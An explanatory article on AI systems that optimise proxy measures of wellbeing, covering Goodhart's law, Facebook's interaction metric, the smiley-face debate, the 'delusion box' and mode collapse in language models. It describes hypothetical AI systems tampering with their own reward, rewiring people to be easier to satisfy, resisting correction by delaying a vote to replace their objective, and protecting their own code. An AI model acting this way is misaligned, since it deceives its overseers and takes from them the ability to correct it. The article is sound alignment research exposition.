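# Stagnation and resistance to change when AI systems optimise proxy measures of wellbeing

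## Measures of wellbeing, and what stagnation means here

An AI system built to raise a measure of happiness, mood or satisfaction can reach a state that scores well and stay there, even though people's lives could be better. In some circumstances, the system would also have reason to resist attempts to change that state. This failure has no settled name. Researchers have written a lot about its parts, such as poor measures, repetitive outputs and systems that resist correction, but rarely about the failure as a whole. Much of the evidence therefore comes from work with other aims.

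In an invented example, a town asks an AI assistant to keep its daily mood score as high as possible. The score is the average of residents' evening ratings, from 0 to 10, of how good they felt that day. The assistant can send messages, arrange events and advise the council. After some months it has found a routine of cheerful messages and free concerts that keeps the score at 8.1. Then the council considers digging up the main street for two years to build a technical college. The assistant predicts a score of 7.6 during the works and 8.1 again afterwards, because residents will get used to the college. Since the plan would lower the score by half a point a day for two years, about 365 points in total, with no later gain, the assistant advises against it and will give the same advice next year.

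Nobody in the town is miserable. Someone who would otherwise have trained there as an electrician may well rate her evenings an 8. Whether the advice was bad depends on what the score doesn't measure.

### What the assistant is doing

The objective is the quantity that designers set a system to increase, here the total of the daily scores. A reward is the number the system receives after it acts, and training strengthens behaviour that led to higher rewards. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in a given situation. In modern systems, this rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, where people cannot simply read it. Optimisation is the search for a policy, or a single action, that increases the objective. The assistant need not want anything or know what a mood is for this process to work. Saying it has "no incentive to leave" a state means only that it can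 find no alternative with a higher expected total.

The council wanted residents to live well, but the goal it wrote down was an average of phone ratings. That average is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what matters. Proxies for wellbeing come in two broad kinds. Affective metrics use signs of feeling, such as mood reports, the sentiment of text, or smiles (which one early proposal relied on). Satisfaction metrics use approval or ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a life-satisfaction survey.

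A proxy for wellbeing can be a model's prediction. *Happiness*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, describes a model that learned from human ratings to score the pleasantness of written scenarios. In a scenario where a runaway train is heading for three people, the model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits one person instead, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. A system could keep ranking its actions with such a model without consulting any residents.

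### Three theories and their nearest measures

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing, meaning what is ultimately good for a person, into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes them and the standard objections.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham's version counts each experience's duration and intensity. The town's mood score is close to this. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines shape official surveys, calls this kind of measure "affect" and regards it as most accurate over a short period such as the last 24 hours. A good affect measure is open to the same objections as hedonism. By Bentham's calculation, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures has a better life than a fulfilled human if the oyster lives long enough. Many people reject that conclusion, and many also reject Robert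 Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for life while they did none of the things they seemed to be doing. Hedonists reply that such intuitions may be useful habits, because people get more pleasure by caring about other things than by pursuing pleasure. The encyclopedia concludes that the quick dismissal of hedonism is unsound.

Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what you want. Economists came to favour this view because choices reveal wants and are easier to observe than feelings. Purchases, clicks and ratings all measure wellbeing in this sense. So, roughly, does the standard survey question about how satisfied someone is with life as a whole, since people have to answer it by comparing their life with what they hoped for. Many psychologists, however, read life satisfaction as contentment. The hard case for this report is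 an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other lives, and he would report high satisfaction every year. Desire theorists can appeal instead to what he would want if he knew the facts, but surveys don't measure that. Even informed desires may not settle what is good for someone. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

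Objective list theories name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people beyond the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist, and some defenders respond with a hybrid theory in which the goods count only when the person also enjoys or wants them. No single question could track such a list. The closest measure is a set of indicators like the OECD's wider framework, which covers income, health, skills, safety and social connections as well as people's own reports. The OECD also measures what it calls eudaimonia, people's sense that their lives are worthwhile and that they are competent and growing. This records a feeling of growth rather than growth itself, so the town's assistant could raise it by telling residents every evening how far they had come.

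By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys, but they still differed on how to measure affect and eudaimonia. Reports of feeling and contentment are therefore the easiest numbers to give an optimiser. The college would show up mainly in slower statistics about skills and work.

### A wellbeing proxy at scale

Facebook has used a proxy of this sort on a service with nearly three billion users. In December 2017, two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, summarised evidence in *Hard Questions* linking passive scrolling to feeling worse and exchanges with friends to feeling better. In one experiment, University of Michigan students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students assigned to post or talk to friends. Other findings were correlations with unclear causes. The next month, Mark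 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour friends, family and groups over businesses and media (Nieman Lab, *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"*, 2018). *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the new metric, "meaningful social interactions", as an explicit proxy for wellbeing.

The metric was several steps removed from anyone's wellbeing. According to the Partnership on AI's reconstruction in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands about which content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions in its ranking. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that the metric relied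 on a points system. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned thirty, with multipliers for how close the two users were. Huang and Krafft (2024), in *Performing Platform Governance*, point out that the metric counted interactions regardless of the attitude behind them, so an angry comment could score as well as a kind one.

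One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but tests that August showed the fall in comments slowing and daily use mostly improving. Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook removed it for civic and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but unwilling to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI is the metric.

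This is good evidence that publishers and parties changed their behaviour to suit the metric, though the 80% figure is one team's estimate, and Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. It is much weaker evidence about whether users ended up worse off. Stray and colleagues found no published outcome data as of 2021. The metric was also never purely about wellbeing, since the company wanted to stop a decline in engagement too. Wellbeing can be measured directly over short periods. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a study in which people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks reported better subjective wellbeing, but it treats long-term wellbeing as a major open problem, partly because the outcomes that matter take months or years to appear.

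### Goodhart's law and wireheading

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Comments and wellbeing may well have been correlated when nobody was trying to increase comments. Optimisation selects for anything that raises the measure, including changes that don't improve wellbeing.

Noise in a test can make a system appear to improve while it gets worse, even without bad faith. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a language model that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the best-scoring one if it seems to beat the current version. Suppose every change alters true performance by μ, a negative number, and each round uses a fresh but noisy test. If the loop accepts a change with probability p, true performance falls by |μ|p per round on average, even though every accepted change shows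 a gain on the test. With a loss of 0.2 points per change and p at one half, the system is on average one point worse after ten rounds. Trying more candidates per round raises p, while using a larger test set lowers it.

Wireheading is more drastic. It means raising a reward or pleasure signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. The word comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres, and in the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work persistently for electrical stimulation of the brain. With AI, wireheading can take two forms. The system may tamper with its own reward, as the town's assistant would if it edited the database to read 10, or it may directly stimulate people's sense of pleasure. *Happiness* warns that a powerful AI told to increase happiness might wirehead humanity in this second way.

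### Stagnation and resistance to change

A system stagnates when it has no incentive to leave a state that scores well on the proxy, though better states exist. Let P(s) be the proxy score in state s and V(s) how well people's lives go there. The system stagnates at s* when P(s*) is high, it can find no course of action with a higher expected total of P than staying, and some reachable state s′ has V(s′) > V(s*).

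Most disputes will be about that last condition. If pleasure were all that mattered and the score measured it perfectly, no state could be better than s* on V without also scoring higher on P, and a town at the top of the scale would have succeeded. A hedonist can still recognise stagnation when the measure is flawed, since a scale that stops at 10 can't record a day better than 10. For anyone who thinks skills or achievement matter in themselves, the gap between P and V is wider.

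A state can also persist because of a lucky measurement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* notes that when a system reuses the same test, a lucky error in the current version's score makes it harder for every new version to replace it. The town's equivalent would be an assistant that compares each new idea with the current routine's score from one unusually sunny month. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism and doesn't isolate its effect.

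A system resists change when its actions prevent or reverse a departure from the present state, including a change to its own objective. Never proposing a college is stagnation, advising the council against one is mild resistance, and delaying a vote to replace the mood score would be serious resistance.

Resistance to change can be healthy. A controller that keeps a town's drinking water clean reverses every departure from its set point. This stability is healthy because it doesn't shut out a better state nearby, and because the engineers can change the set point if they learn of one. Wireheading is one of several routes to stagnation. An assistant that has written 10 into the database has nothing to gain by leaving that state, but the assistant in the example got stuck with genuine scores.

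Lock-in is a broader term for a condition in which values, beliefs or institutions become very hard to change for a long time. It can arise even where nobody is maximising happiness. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a formal model of a group made up of one language model and N−1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. The language model gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the language model's answer a weight λ₂. Users don't realise that the answer already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice, and their excess confidence feeds back to the language model in the next round. When (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the probability that the group settles on the truth is zero. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The formal model omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its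 users, both of which work against this outcome. The town's stagnation is milder, since one council vote could still end it.

### Where change can stop

Change can stop in the system's outputs, in the people it serves, or in its objective. The town's assistant might send the same cheerful message every evening. Machine-learning researchers call it mode collapse when a model's varied outputs narrow to a few similar ones. Residents might stop asking for a college because they no longer imagine having one. Or the council might keep using the mood score long after people began to doubt it.

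These do not always occur together in practice. Facebook's feed never repeated itself, and the people posting to it changed their behaviour a good deal, but the metric stayed the same for most content. Executives defended the metric, not the ranking software, so this was not resistance by the system in the sense defined above. The example does qualify the Partnership on AI post's reassurance that the humans in charge of today's systems are free to change the objective as needed. Facebook's managers had that freedom, but by then the company had business reasons to keep the metric high.

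Meta has since given users more say over what it recommends. *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes tools that let people write what they want to see more or less of and have their recommendations change within the same session. The ranking still draws on likes, comments and viewing, and Meta still chooses what it should maximise.

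## Why a happiness maximiser would settle on one state

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the early proposal to reward machines for smiles. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. Hibbard preferred this to laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average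 happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a machine built this way could satisfy its values with a euphoric drug or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. It would appear to work until it had the physical power to make them. Hibbard answered that an intelligent system predicts the long-term effects of its actions rather than chasing immediate signals. It would therefore learn that happiness goes with family life, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness. He pointed out that babies start out loving their mothers for warmth and milk and come to value much more about them.

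In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter asking whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy in molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory, since the AI would be clever enough to control a galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) had already replied by email that telling two pictures apart is easy, but the system also has to classify them, and many rules for doing so fit the same training examples. If the positive examples are three smiling people and the negative ones are dogs, cats, boats and a car, then "a smiling person" and "anything with the shape of a smile" both fit every example. Extra computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the pictures shows which rule the designers had in mind. The AI also wouldn't catch the mistake by reading over its instructions because, as Yudkowsky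 had put it six days earlier, the AI is the code and isn't given the code to look over.

Hibbard was largely right about recognition, since today's image models rarely confuse a smiley with a person. But Yudkowsky argues in his later essay *Magical Categories* that a proxy measure can fail even when the machine learns it perfectly. Suppose the machine learns exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can score higher by fixing human faces into permanent smiles and making copies of them.

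Hibbard revised the design as the argument went on, pointing to his 2004 version, in which the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like and check whether people agreed. Another list member, Robin Lee Powell, thought the machine would find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which they associate with activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. He was moving from measuring how people feel to measuring how satisfied they are with their lives. Powell doubted this would help, because a machine could keep the "satisfaction centers" switched on just as well.

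Six years later Hibbard conceded something close to Powell's point. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and called it moot.

Nobody in this exchange was discussing stagnation itself, but the drug, the mannequins and the permanent smile are all arrangements that the machine would keep repeating once it had found them. Explaining why it wouldn't switch to something else requires a further argument.

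### When exploring stops paying

In the essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, and expects it to replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time.

1. People value novelty partly for its own sake. Evolution favoured a dislike of repetition because it made our ancestors explore, but what we inherited is the dislike itself, which remains even when exploring brings no other benefit.
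2. A system without that value has only one reason to try something new, which is that the new thing might score higher.
3. Trials take time that the system could have spent on its best known option, and worthwhile discoveries get rarer as the search goes on.
4. At some point, then, another trial costs more than it is likely to bring in. From then on the system does best by repeating the best option it has found.

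Yudkowsky adds that such a future would contain almost nothing of value, but someone can reject that judgement and still accept the four steps.

Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploring means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them, and exploiting means using the best option known so far.

An invented case shows where exploring stops. An assistant plans one resident's next 10,000 days, about 27 years. The best activity it knows scores 9 a day. A new activity usually scores 5, but with probability p it turns out to score 9.5, and the resident can then do it every day. A failed trial loses 4 points. A successful one gains half a point a day for 10,000 days, or 5,000 points. Trying something new is worthwhile when

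5,000p > 4(1 − p),

which means when p is greater than 4/5,004, or about 1 in 1,250. Below that, the assistant gets the highest expected total by scheduling the same activity every day. Planning several trials ahead doesn't change the answer, because each failure leaves fewer days in which to enjoy a success and no better chance of one.

The assistant probably won't know p in advance. If it starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n failures in a row its estimate for the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With no successes, it would stop trying after 1,111 days, roughly three years. The remaining 24 years would all be alike, and it would receive no new evidence about what it was missing.

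The point at which the maximiser stops running trials depends heavily on the details. In general, a trial is worthwhile when its probability of success, p, is greater than c/(c + G), where c is the loss from a failed trial and G is the total gain from a successful one.

| Change to the example | Failed trial loses | Success gains | Trials pay above a chance of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
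| Only 1,000 days remain | 4 | 500 | 1 in 126 |
| Best activity scores 9.9, a success scores 10 | 4.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 205 |
| Resident tires of the best activity, which falls to 7 | 2 | 25,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| A success stays useful for only 100 days | 4 | 50 | 1 in 14 |
| A success also suits 9,999 other residents | 4 | 50 million | 1 in 12.5 million |

The last row matters for any large system. When the assistant can learn something from one person's bad evening that helps thousands of others, exploring remains worthwhile even if each trial is very unlikely to succeed. A system that could test ideas in simulation would lose even less happiness per trial. The argument is therefore little help in predicting when a maximiser would settle, and with a long enough future, that could take a very long time.

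### Would a maximiser get bored anyway?

Some commenters on *Value is Fragile* thought that something like boredom would arise in almost any capable system. A system that repeats itself may be stuck at a local optimum, an option better than everything close to it but worse than something further away. Any system with an ambitious goal has reason to avoid that, so it would keep exploring whether or not its designers cared about novelty.

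This reply is right about the search, but the search still ends in the same place. The 1,111 days of trials in the example are a useful kind of boredom, and they stop when more trials are no longer expected to raise the score. The reply works best for goals that always leave room for improvement, as scientific knowledge may, but a ten-point happiness scale has a maximum. At 9.9 the score can rise by only a tenth of a point, and the assistant should stop trying once the chance of success falls below 1 in 205.

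People's boredom offers better protection. If a resident tires of an activity and rates her evenings lower, the assistant has much more to gain from finding a new one. As long as a happiness maximiser can't alter the people it serves, it would therefore provide a fair amount of variety rather than repeat one experience. But it would provide only the variety that affects ratings. In the town with the mood score, a rotation of a dozen concerts might be enough to keep residents from getting bored, and the technical college would still lose out. If a system could alter people so that they never tired of anything, that might be easier than looking for new activities. Hibbard came to see this as an error in his own proposal.

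Another reply is that the world keeps changing, so old knowledge goes out of date and exploring stays worthwhile. Change makes exploring more valuable when it spoils an old favourite or opens up new options, but it also shortens the time for which a discovery is useful. If a discovery lasts 100 days instead of 10,000, a trial is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least about 1 in 14. Where things change every few days, an improvement of half a point doesn't make up for a bad evening. A system with enough control over its surroundings could also gain by preventing the change.

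Other commenters thought the argument applies only to a system with no serious rivals, because competitors that kept learning would overtake one that had stopped. This objection limits predictions about whole galaxies, but it matters less for a town with a single assistant. It also matters less if the rivals all compete on the same mood score, since each would have reason to copy whichever routine scored highest.

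### Would an intelligent system know better?

Richard Loosemore, a mathematician and physicist at Wells College, rejected this whole class of scenario. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from the idea that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip. Such a machine would have to be intelligent enough that nobody could stop it, yet believe that benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. In a variant, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in bottles. Loosemore notes that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed that.

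Loosemore also argues that the machine would know its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. So when its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake, it has good reason to think they may be right. Only a machine with a built-in certainty about its own conclusions, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, could reply that it doesn't care. He thinks such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

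Loosemore blames the scenarios on the type of AI they assume, which has explicit goal statements and calculates expected utility. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single goal statement controls the whole system. He counts human brains as such systems, and thinks neural networks are closer to them than logic-based systems are.

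His doubts about a single explicit goal have some merit, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. But the problem remains, because Yudkowsky's smiley-face example was itself a neural network that had learned the wrong rule. The argument about fallibility has a larger gap, which is that a system can be unsure of its reasoning but certain of its objective. The town's assistant might be very unsure whether the concerts produce an 8.1, and would accept correction about that. If the council complains that it meant something other than the mood score, the complaint isn't evidence about how residents will rate their evenings. It would affect the assistant's choices only if the designers had made the council's intentions part of the objective or built in a rule to follow them.

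Loosemore does want such a rule. He describes "checking code" that compares a plan with what the programmers intended before the machine acts on it. He quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers, and replies that a machine required to ask people first can't rewire them before asking. This reply works if asking first is a fixed rule, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies if asking is one more quantity for the machine to increase.

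Neither position does much about milder stagnation. The town's assistant does nothing violently against anyone's will, and if it asked the council to approve another year of concerts, the council might well agree.

### Variety as something the measure leaves out

The boredom argument explains why a system would settle. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that describes what the settled state would lack. The paper's model represents the world by L attributes, all of which people care about. Utility, U, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the system maximises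 that proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score would then rise, so the process would not have converged.

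Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with 5 of each, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community wellbeing. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

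Diversity disappears in this example, even though the proxy doesn't penalise it, because it takes up room that could go to something the proxy rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this first theorem isn't surprising, and that the final state may not even be a bad one. To show that optimising a fixed proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, they need two more conditions. First, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough lower bound. Second, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition tends to hold when there are diminishing returns.

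Variety in residents' lives could be an attribute that the town's mood score omits, as the feed's proxy omits diversity. The theorem then applies wherever variety competes with the mood score for time, money or street space, as the college does. It applies less well where variety itself raises people's ratings, because the proxy then depends on variety. The theorem also assumes that nobody updates the proxy while the system is optimising, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest such updates as a remedy. Because it assumes that the system optimises until it converges, the theorem can't show that a system will settle, only what goes missing if one does.

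### The delusion box

So far the scores have come from real events in people's lives. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what would happen if an agent (a system that chooses actions) could also edit what it observes. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a rational learner that no real computer could run. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. This box, a formal version of wireheading, lets the agent alter its incoming observations with any program it chooses.

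The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to report 1 every time. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), because the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. If the agent averages 0.81 without the box, which is the town's 8.1 rescaled to between 0 and 1, this threshold is about 84%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already become sure enough by exploring.

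Two of the other agents also use the box. The goal-seeking agent scores by reaching a goal quickly, but it can judge success only by its observations, so it shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent scores by guessing its next observation correctly, so it does best by feeding itself completely predictable observations, which is probably the purest case of stagnation in the paper.

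The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more hypotheses about the world, and observations it has written for itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau argue that its ideal version, which already knows the true environment, won't use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent's objective rewards novelty, although it doesn't concern anyone's happiness.

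A reward-seeking agent in the box can falsify its reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it stays well informed about the world and isn't necessarily harmless or inert. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite an agent's code. They define a survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its original code is intact, and argue that in some of these environments it stops exploring. If an action makes the environment delete its program for a step, the agent will eventually give up that action for good, and will never find out if the action later becomes harmless. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent with a box behaves exactly like this survival agent, because it only has to stay intact to keep receiving a reward of 1.

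Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments and do not present them as theorems. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests experiments with more realistic boxes, for example in a detailed physics simulation where an agent could bend the light around it to distort its own view.

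To avoid this problem, Hibbard also proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, not how they look to him. Such an agent would have reason to avoid the box, because false observations would make its model less accurate. Hibbard shows this in two simple examples but does not prove it in general. In the town, an assistant whose objective referred to residents' actual moods would gain nothing by writing 10 into the database. It would still advise against the college, because the works would lower actual moods too.

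## Language models that converge on one cheerful answer

### The wedding parties

A real language model once behaved a little like the theoretical agents described so far. Researchers at OpenAI were training a GPT model, which continues any text a user gives it, to write passages that a second model would score as having positive sentiment. They accidentally optimised it too strongly for that score, and nearly every story it wrote then ended in a wedding party, whatever the opening. Usually the plot led there sensibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

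The wedding story is an anecdote. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told it to another researcher, who published it online in 2022 as a rough recollection. The account includes no transcripts, counts or training settings, and the team had tried only openings from a collection of fiction. OpenAI has published samples from a similar failure. It trained a model to summarise online posts, using a score learned from human ratings. When it pushed the training too far, the summaries fell into one template with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". These samples make the anecdote more plausible but don't confirm it.

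The score measured how positive the words were, not how readers felt. Someone who has just been through a divorce might feel worse after reading about a tenth wedding party, and a sad story can be a comfort. The score is an affective metric, but only very distantly related to wellbeing. The case is useful mainly because the mathematics behind this kind of training is simple and explains how one ending can crowd out the rest.

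### How one ending takes over

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. At this stage it is a base model, and its continuations of a text can vary widely. Preference training comes later. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict which ones they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the wedding case, a sentiment predictor took the place of the reward model.

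Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because a model that chases reward alone may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away from where it started.

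At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the total. For that to hold, r(y) − β ln(new probability of y / old probability of y) must be the same for every text y, where r(y) is the reward for y. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

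Suppose the original model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding. A wedding scores 5 points more than any other ending, and the others all score the same. At β = 1, weddings have a weight of 0.001 × e⁵, or about 0.148, against 0.999 for everything else. Their new probability is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999), or about 13%.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of stories ending in a wedding |
|---|---|
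| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.99% |

Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 turns weddings from an occasional ending into almost the only one.

The same formula explains why the model might settle on weddings instead of a mixture of happy endings. Suppose birthday parties start out as common as weddings but score half a point less. Weddings then become about 1.6 times as common as birthdays at β = 1, and about 148 times as common at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, small differences in score can have a large effect, even if they are errors in the predictor. The OpenAI sentiment predictor was probably weak, and may have been more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

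This objective does not reward variety across stories. Residents tire of the same concert, but the predictor scores each story separately, so the thousandth wedding scores as high as the first. Ordinary preference training has the same problem. If one joke is slightly better than all the others a model can produce, telling it to everyone gets the highest average score. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were among the same 25 jokes.

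The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, which real training may never reach. It also only reweights texts the original model could already have written. Nobody has published the value of β for the wedding model.

### Book reviews with nothing bad in them

Companies train their assistants on people's ratings, which are a satisfaction metric, and the models can become very cheerful even though the companies did not set out to make every text cheerful. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had five language models write up to ten reviews of every book. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the labels for each book on a scale from 0 (all negative) to 1 (all positive).

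They counted the books whose average was above 0.95. A book with ten or fewer reviews can pass that mark only if every review is positive.

| Writer of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 after training on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which also had preference training | 82.1% |
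| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model was nearly as critical as the human reviewers. GPT-4 had nothing bad to say about any of the 742 books.

Wu and colleagues tried several simple remedies. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person, with a fairly high temperature (which makes the model choose less likely words more often), cut its share from 82.1% to 58.1%. Personas barely helped GPT-4, which stayed at 97.6%. Raising the temperature further made the text less coherent, and at the most random setting only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were usable.

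They conclude that preference training hurts diversity most. The comparison only partly supports this, because Vicuna had no preference training of its own and still lost about half as much diversity, relative to the base model, as Llama-2-chat did. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat also learned from different examples, so the difference in diversity between them could have other causes.

Narrowing can also be useful. When Wu and colleagues had models solve programming problems, the solutions resembled one another far more than human solutions did, but they were more than twice as likely to be correct. A programmer may be glad to get the best method every time, but a reader deciding whether to buy a novel no longer sees the bad reviews.

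### Returning to the usual answer

A model that gives one answer most of the time could still be easy to steer towards others. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama-2. In one experiment, both models invented customers and wrote each one's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model repeatedly used a few first names, such as Emily and Samantha, while the base model's names varied much more.

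In another experiment, Mohammadi had both models continue the phrase "Grace Hopper was", which refers to the American computing pioneer. Mohammadi compared the meanings of the continuations using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The chat model's outputs formed distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. When Mohammadi pushed the chat model's text off its usual course partway through, it returned to one of its usual answers, whereas the base model was more flexible.

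Mohammadi compares these usual answers to attractor states, which are states that a dynamical system moves towards from many different starting points. After a disturbance, a model can return to its usual answer just by assigning the familiar continuation a higher probability at each word. This looks a little like resistance to change, but it requires no plan to protect anything. A short biography of a real person is also a weak test, because every version draws on the same facts. Even after a sentence about Hopper's love of skydiving, her biography should go on to mention her career in computing.

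In a third experiment, Mohammadi had the models write the background of a start-up's chief executive and calculated the entropy of the five most likely words at each step, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each word. Entropy is high when several words are about equally likely and close to zero when one is far more likely than the rest. The base model's average entropy was significantly higher.

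### Whether preference training is the cause

Mode collapse got much of its early attention because of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. The researcher who published the wedding story also reported that this model strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. When asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no one answer and that it was up to the individual to decide. If the researcher rewrote a sentence in the middle of that reply, the model sometimes still ended with the same sentence, word for word.

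The researcher blamed RLHF, and nobody corrected this for months. OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate answers written by people, along with model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The researcher published a correction and apologised. The bugs example was also less extreme than it had seemed. Someone else checked the probabilities and found that the evasive reply came up about 36% of the time, and a reply that bugs are real came up about half the time.

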